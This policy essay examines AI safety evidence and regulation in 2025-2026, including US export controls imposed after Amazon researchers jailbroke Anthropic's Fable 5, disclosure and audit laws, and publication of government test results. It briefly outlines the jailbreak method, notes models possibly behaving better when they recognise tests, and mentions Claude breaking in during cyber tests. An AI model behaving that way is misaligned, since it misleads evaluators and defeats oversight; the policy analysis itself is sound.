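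Still, these findings did not supply a legal threshold. Bommasani and colleagues discussed thresholds based on measures such as the computing power used to train a model or its number of users. OpenAI's "medium", Anthropic's safeguard levels and Google's early warning are each company's own categories, so a legislature could not easily use them to set a common threshold. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it does not depend on how hard a company tested its model. In this case, system cards helped persuade experts that the risk was growing, but neither the cards nor government tests determined where a rule should begin. This is only one state's report, and legislators elsewhere may have relied on different evidence.

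The June executive order comes closer to a threshold based on government tests, since the NSA decides which models the order covers, but those tests are classified. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official gave a much rougher threshold. The official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration.

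This made one company's product the standard of comparison. Published tests only partly supported what the official said. The UK institute had found GPT-5.5 about level with the first version of Mythos Preview but behind the second. Two weeks after the official spoke, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 following talks with the administration. That model may have met the standard, or the standard may have changed.

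### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 had stronger ones and went on general sale. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version without the department's approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

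The decision began with a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and then spoke to Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

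The government did not publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had regularly used this power for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

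Most of what the public knows about the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In its 30 June post, the company added that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities this way and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

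Anthropic's account has some outside support, which it needs because the company was defending one of its most valuable products. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had given her the report. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls. The part that Fortune (2026) quotes is about the harm of taking good tools from defenders, so it is better evidence of the controls' downsides than of how serious the jailbreak was.

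A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Officials might reasonably have worried about the company's attitude even if the first jailbreak was minor. But that worry is separate from evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted.

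Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the US institute, had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testing weakened the case for the controls. CAISI has not published these tests, so the public learned of the finding only from Anthropic, the company it favoured.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, a condition too vague for another developer to know what it would have to do.

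On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask what standards it had applied (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but asked how the government decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, whether outside experts can take part, and how a company can contest a decision. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. None of the offices they wrote to immediately responded to CyberScoop's request for comment (*Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*).

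The senators' own evidence was uneven. They argued that unpredictable controls would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. The timing gives their argument some support, but the price could have risen for other reasons.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Critics who called the restrictions on Mythos Preview a publicity move similarly dismissed the warnings as marketing.

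In its June statements, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. The statements did not respond to Sacks directly. Equal rules only partly answer his charge, because they can still favour a large company that can spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

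The export controls count against the simplest version of Sacks's theory. Anthropic had repeatedly described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, which probably made a jailbreak of Fable 5 sound much more alarming than a jailbreak of an ordinary product. If the warnings were a plan to win favourable rules, the plan led to Anthropic losing its best models for 18 days. But a company can pursue its own interests badly, so this does not show that Anthropic's motives were pure.

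Capture is a more serious worry in the work that followed. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks, which Anthropic hoped would help form the basis of industry-wide rules. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first. The criterion is sensible, but the companies that wrote it will benefit from low scores. Outsiders will also have to rely on those companies for the scores unless government testers publish their own comparisons.

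### Does demanding strong evidence favour the industry?

Sacks complained that a developer exaggerates risks to get regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worried instead that companies hold back evidence and then benefit when governments refuse to act without it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate too closely, because a written record of a danger can help someone sue them.

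Casper and colleagues argued that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new, hard to measure or embarrassing to industry. They compared this with tobacco and fossil fuel companies' calls for more research to delay regulation. They also pointed out that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

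Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a model. Process rules govern how developers work, such as requirements to assess risks, keep records and report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. They listed 15 process measures and judged in February 2025 that the UK had adopted only one, the creation of an institute.

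Supporters of evidence-based policy worry more about acting too soon. Pointless rules still cost money and may keep useful tools from people who need them. The 2024 article argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wanted governments to depart from existing rules only once they understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with other computer systems.

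Much of this disagreement disappears for rules about disclosure and testing. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, was also a lead writer of the California report, which counted predictions and simulations as evidence, as well as observed harm. The report recommended transparency, outside testing and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. Two of the five people with undisclosed ties, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, also worked on the report, so their ties did not stop it from favouring disclosure.

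The events of 2026 support both arguments. Casar and the other lawmakers could not get logs or a count of earlier incidents, and nobody could reasonably expect them to prove a pattern from records only the companies held. That favours Casper and colleagues' case for process rules. But the export controls were a drastic substantive restriction based on evidence the government would not show, and Casado's question about marginal risk was the right one to ask about Amazon's jailbreak. Casper and colleagues also go too far in calling the possible costs of process rules practically negligible. Registering a model may take only paperwork, but a serious outside assessment takes time and skilled people.

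### Would more government publication have changed these decisions?

More government evidence might have made Newsom's veto easier to defend. He had objected that nobody had shown evidence of catastrophic harm, and the results that the institutes published in 2024 showed weak safeguards but modest abilities. In 2025, newer government results would have given the California report something to compare with the companies' own ratings. The report's main recommendations would probably have been the same, since government tests cannot replace information about what happens inside a company.

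More test results would have had little influence on the lawmakers who wrote in August, because they were responding to real incidents. But they quickly cited the UK institute's account of its own incident, so Congress will use government evidence when it is public and relevant. The UK institute had already published its tests of Mythos Preview seven weeks before the June executive order. Further reports might have drawn more attention to OpenAI's models, but the government would most likely still have acted.

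Publication could have mattered most for the export controls. If CAISI had reported on 9 June that Fable 5's safeguards were strong but that some narrow jailbreaks were inevitable, officials would have found it harder to treat one such jailbreak as an emergency. But they did not need a published report to learn this. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and the UK institute to try to break the safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object.

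Politics and mistrust explain the speed and severity of the controls better than the source of the evidence does. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Then, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 Mythos users the government had already approved. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such links. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

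The administration also had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, so dislike of Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. But OpenAI's limits came out of discussions, while Anthropic was given a 90-minute deadline and a legal order. A public CAISI report would probably not have prevented that order, since officials decided within about a day. It might have shortened the 18 days that followed, because Anthropic could have cited the government's own findings in negotiations.

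## What would put more independent results on the public record?

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, no American official had a duty to publish what the US institute had found about the model's safeguards. Laws and agreements adopted since 2025 call for more publication but mostly put the duty on developers. Of these, only the Illinois law requires an outsider's report to be made public, and it lets the company redact the report first.

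| Rule | What the developer must publish | When | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its own risk assessments and their results | By the model's release | The state, if a violation comes to light |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, from January 2027 | The state |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No fixed date | The EU's AI Office, which gets fuller versions |
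| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Audit report within 30 days of receiving it, from 2028 | An independent auditor and the state |
| White House accord | A timeline for safety controls, but no audit findings | By 31 December 2026 | An auditor the company hires |

### What developers must disclose

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the report to summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Catastrophic risk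 means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Under this law, Google's three-week delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal, if the model used enough computing power to be covered. But the law doesn't require a developer to publish an outside tester's findings unless the developer's own framework treats the outside test as part of its assessment. A company could comply by writing only that the UK institute had tested the model for a week, which is about as much as readers learned about outside testing from the 2024 cards.

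The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that called its safeguards robust after an institute had broken them would be taking a legal risk. But the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith, and state lawyers would first have to learn what the institute had found.

Developers may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This improves on the older cards, where readers often could not tell that anything was missing. But because the law requires only summaries, a developer can leave out an unfavorable number without redacting anything.

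About every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will report each year on safety incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so Claude's break-ins during cyber tests would probably not count.

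New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the transparency reports the Act requires as identical to California's, and New York allows redactions on similar grounds.

California and New York both considered outside audits and dropped them. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 with annual audits from 2030, a start date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of the New York law also included audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the result. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes California's own expert report, which warned that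 "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort what the public understands.

The European Union relies more on its regulator than on public disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU AI Act, under which developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. They publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

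Under the code, developers are expected to bring in independent evaluators for these models, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. European officials should therefore see more outside results than Californians do, but the European public may see fewer.

### Will the audit findings be public?

Illinois kept the audits that the other two states had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. That opposition had little effect in the legislature, where the House voted 110 to 0 for the bill and the Senate voted 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

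The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require auditors to read this material on its premises and may restrict their note-taking.

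The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives developers discretion over them. Even the state's attorney general receives the redacted version. If an unredacted copy reaches state officials, it is exempt from freedom of information requests.

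The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law, not how dangerous its models are. A developer could pass with weak tests if those were the tests its own framework promised. But the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a conscientious auditor would have to compare the company's public summaries with its internal results. That could reveal a test left out of a system card, an omission ordinary readers cannot detect. Because audits are annual, the finding might come after the company had already replaced the model.

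The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 will have auditors sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the report. The reported terms include no promise to publish the findings. The board can order fixes if the report is bad, which may make models safer, but the public might learn only that the company has an auditor.

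Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord has a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from strict rules on who may offer them. The question is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

### Legal powers for the institutes

British ministers have promised AI legislation but have not committed to compulsory testing. In June 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would require testing before release. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the institute's parent department, replied in July that the government would "bring forward AI legislation". In April 2026 Narayan answered a similar question without mentioning new legislation, and wrote that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

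The position shifted slightly on 8 July, when Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Narayan also defended the voluntary system, arguing that the institute already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which weakened that defence considerably.

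A British law might not have helped in that case. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A right to test also would not inform the public if the institute kept the results to itself, so the law would have to require publication as well as access.

American proposals also lack a duty to publish. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the US institute's existing work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argues that this would protect the institute from a hostile administration, but does not mention any duty to publish. Without one, the White House could still tell the institute to keep its reports private, even if the bill became law.

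A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the institute and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This would partly answer Desai's question. But the draft would also override some state laws, and Transformer reports that this all but ended its chances in the current Congress.

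The same conflict arose in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. If the override covered SB 315, the bill would have given officials more power while removing the only audit reports the public was guaranteed.

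Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators to keep strong state laws and make independent audits mandatory. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for "substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations" but did not specify who would publish the findings or when, the details that matter most here. A short clause could settle both by requiring the institute to publish the name of each model it tested, the dates and scope of the tests, and the main findings within a fixed time after the model's release, and to explain any omissions.

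### Better terms for voluntary testing

Neither government needs a new law to publish more. The easiest change would be a public register of tests, listing the model, the date, the subjects covered and the kind of access the developer gave. The existing totals are out of date. In April 2026 Narayan said the UK institute had tested "over 30" models, the same figure as in October 2025. A register would show whether a developer had stopped cooperating, and it would contain nothing an attacker could use.

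The institutes could also ask for access agreements that let them publish named results once a model is on sale, unless the developer can show that a particular passage reveals a trade secret. They would then not need permission for each report, which a developer has the most reason to refuse when the results are bad. But this would remove only the developer's veto, so it would not have helped the US institute in June 2026, when its own government was the obstacle.

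Publishing after a fixed delay would deal with the problem of unrepaired weaknesses. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An institute could do the same with jailbreaks. Capability results need less time, because there is usually nothing to repair. One of the joint reports of 2024 came out four weeks after the developer's card and the other came out 13 days after, so 30 days seems realistic. After a much longer delay, the report would often describe a model people had stopped using.

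If a finding stays dangerous, the institute could publish a summary and keep the details in a restricted annex. The American government endorsed this general approach before its own institute had tested an unreleased model. *AI System Disclosures* (March 2024), from the Commerce Department agency NTIA, recommended sharing some information with the public and giving sensitive information only to groups trusted to protect it, including government. It also warned that disclosures are less useful when companies choose the form than when they are standard and regular. It suggested that the government could help people find these documents, as it does with EDGAR, the public database of companies' financial filings.

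In a report with an annex, the decision about what to restrict matters more than the format. Under the state laws the developer decides, but for an institute's own report the institute should decide, after the developer has had a chance to object. For biology, the public summary might give only the model's name and whether it did better or worse than experts, without the questions or the procedures. Even that would be more than either institute has published about any named model's biological abilities since 2024.

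Third-party evaluators can publish when a government will not, but their agreements need similar protection. For METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could remove confidential evidence, but METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and whether any finding depended significantly on it. These terms would be a good minimum for other evaluators if they also stopped the developer from blocking a whole report, which Anthropic could have done with METR's October review.

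### The comparison with car crash tests

ABC News contrasts AI testing with car testing by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that crashes cars with dummies inside. The agency analyses and publishes the results, and sets national safety standards. It usually gets its cars from dealers, as a customer would, and rates them with up to five stars. Carmakers must show the rating on a new car's window sticker.

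American carmakers also check their own products, and they certify that new cars meet the legal standards without needing government approval before sale. A public safety regime can rely heavily on manufacturers' tests and still provide independent evidence, but the government must be able to obtain the product without the maker's permission and publish its own results whether or not the maker likes them. The AI institutes can already obtain any model on general sale without the developer's permission.

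The comparison with crash testing does not hold for models that are not on sale. An independent tester could not have bought access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected companies. A car stays much the same after it is sold, but a developer can change a model's filters overnight, so a rating for safeguards would need a date and frequent retests. AI tests also become too easy sooner than crash tests do, as the UK institute found when Mythos Preview solved all of the institute's longest cyber tasks.

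Testing AI models differs from crash-testing cars in three ways. An attacker looks for a model's weak points and keeps trying until a jailbreak works, whereas a crash test drives the car into a fixed concrete wall. Some models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which a car cannot do. Finally, publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, while publishing the speed and angle of a crash helps nobody cause one.

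A star rating for models would also influence fewer buyers, because weak biological safeguards mostly endanger people other than the customer. The rating would be more useful to governments, insurers and companies that must defend themselves against other people's use of the model.

### Would compulsory publication backfire?

Developers might give testers less access if they knew that every result would become public, though there is a little evidence against this. At the end of April 2026, the UK institute publicly reported that its testers had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI still let the institute test its next model, GPT-5.6, and Transformer reports that that model's system card listed multiple vulnerabilities the institute had found. OpenAI is only one company, and it might have reacted differently to a result that threatened a launch.

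The objection is much stronger if publication is compulsory but testing is voluntary. A developer could then avoid bad publicity by not inviting outside testers, and SB 53 would allow it to report that none were involved. A duty to publish test results should therefore come with a duty to allow tests, or it should at first cover only released models, which an institute can test without the developer's help.

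A developer that feared publication might also keep letting testers in but share less with them. The best work on safeguards has depended on non-public tools and details, which a developer could withhold without openly refusing anything. This would be harder to notice than a loss of access. Illinois has a reasonable compromise, in which auditors see unredacted material and the public gets a redacted report. An institute could also list in its report any access it requested and did not receive, so that holding back would have some consequence for the developer.

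Testers have good reason to withhold attack methods, since publishing them could spread hazardous details. For the same reason, it makes sense to wait longer before naming the model with the weakest safeguards than before publishing a capability score. For models that anyone can download, though, waiting would mainly keep defenders uninformed, because nobody can fix the copies already in circulation.

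If an institute added a restricted annex only when it had found something alarming, attackers could tell from the annex's existence which models to study. The institute should therefore write an annex for every model, including those for which it has little or no sensitive information to withhold.
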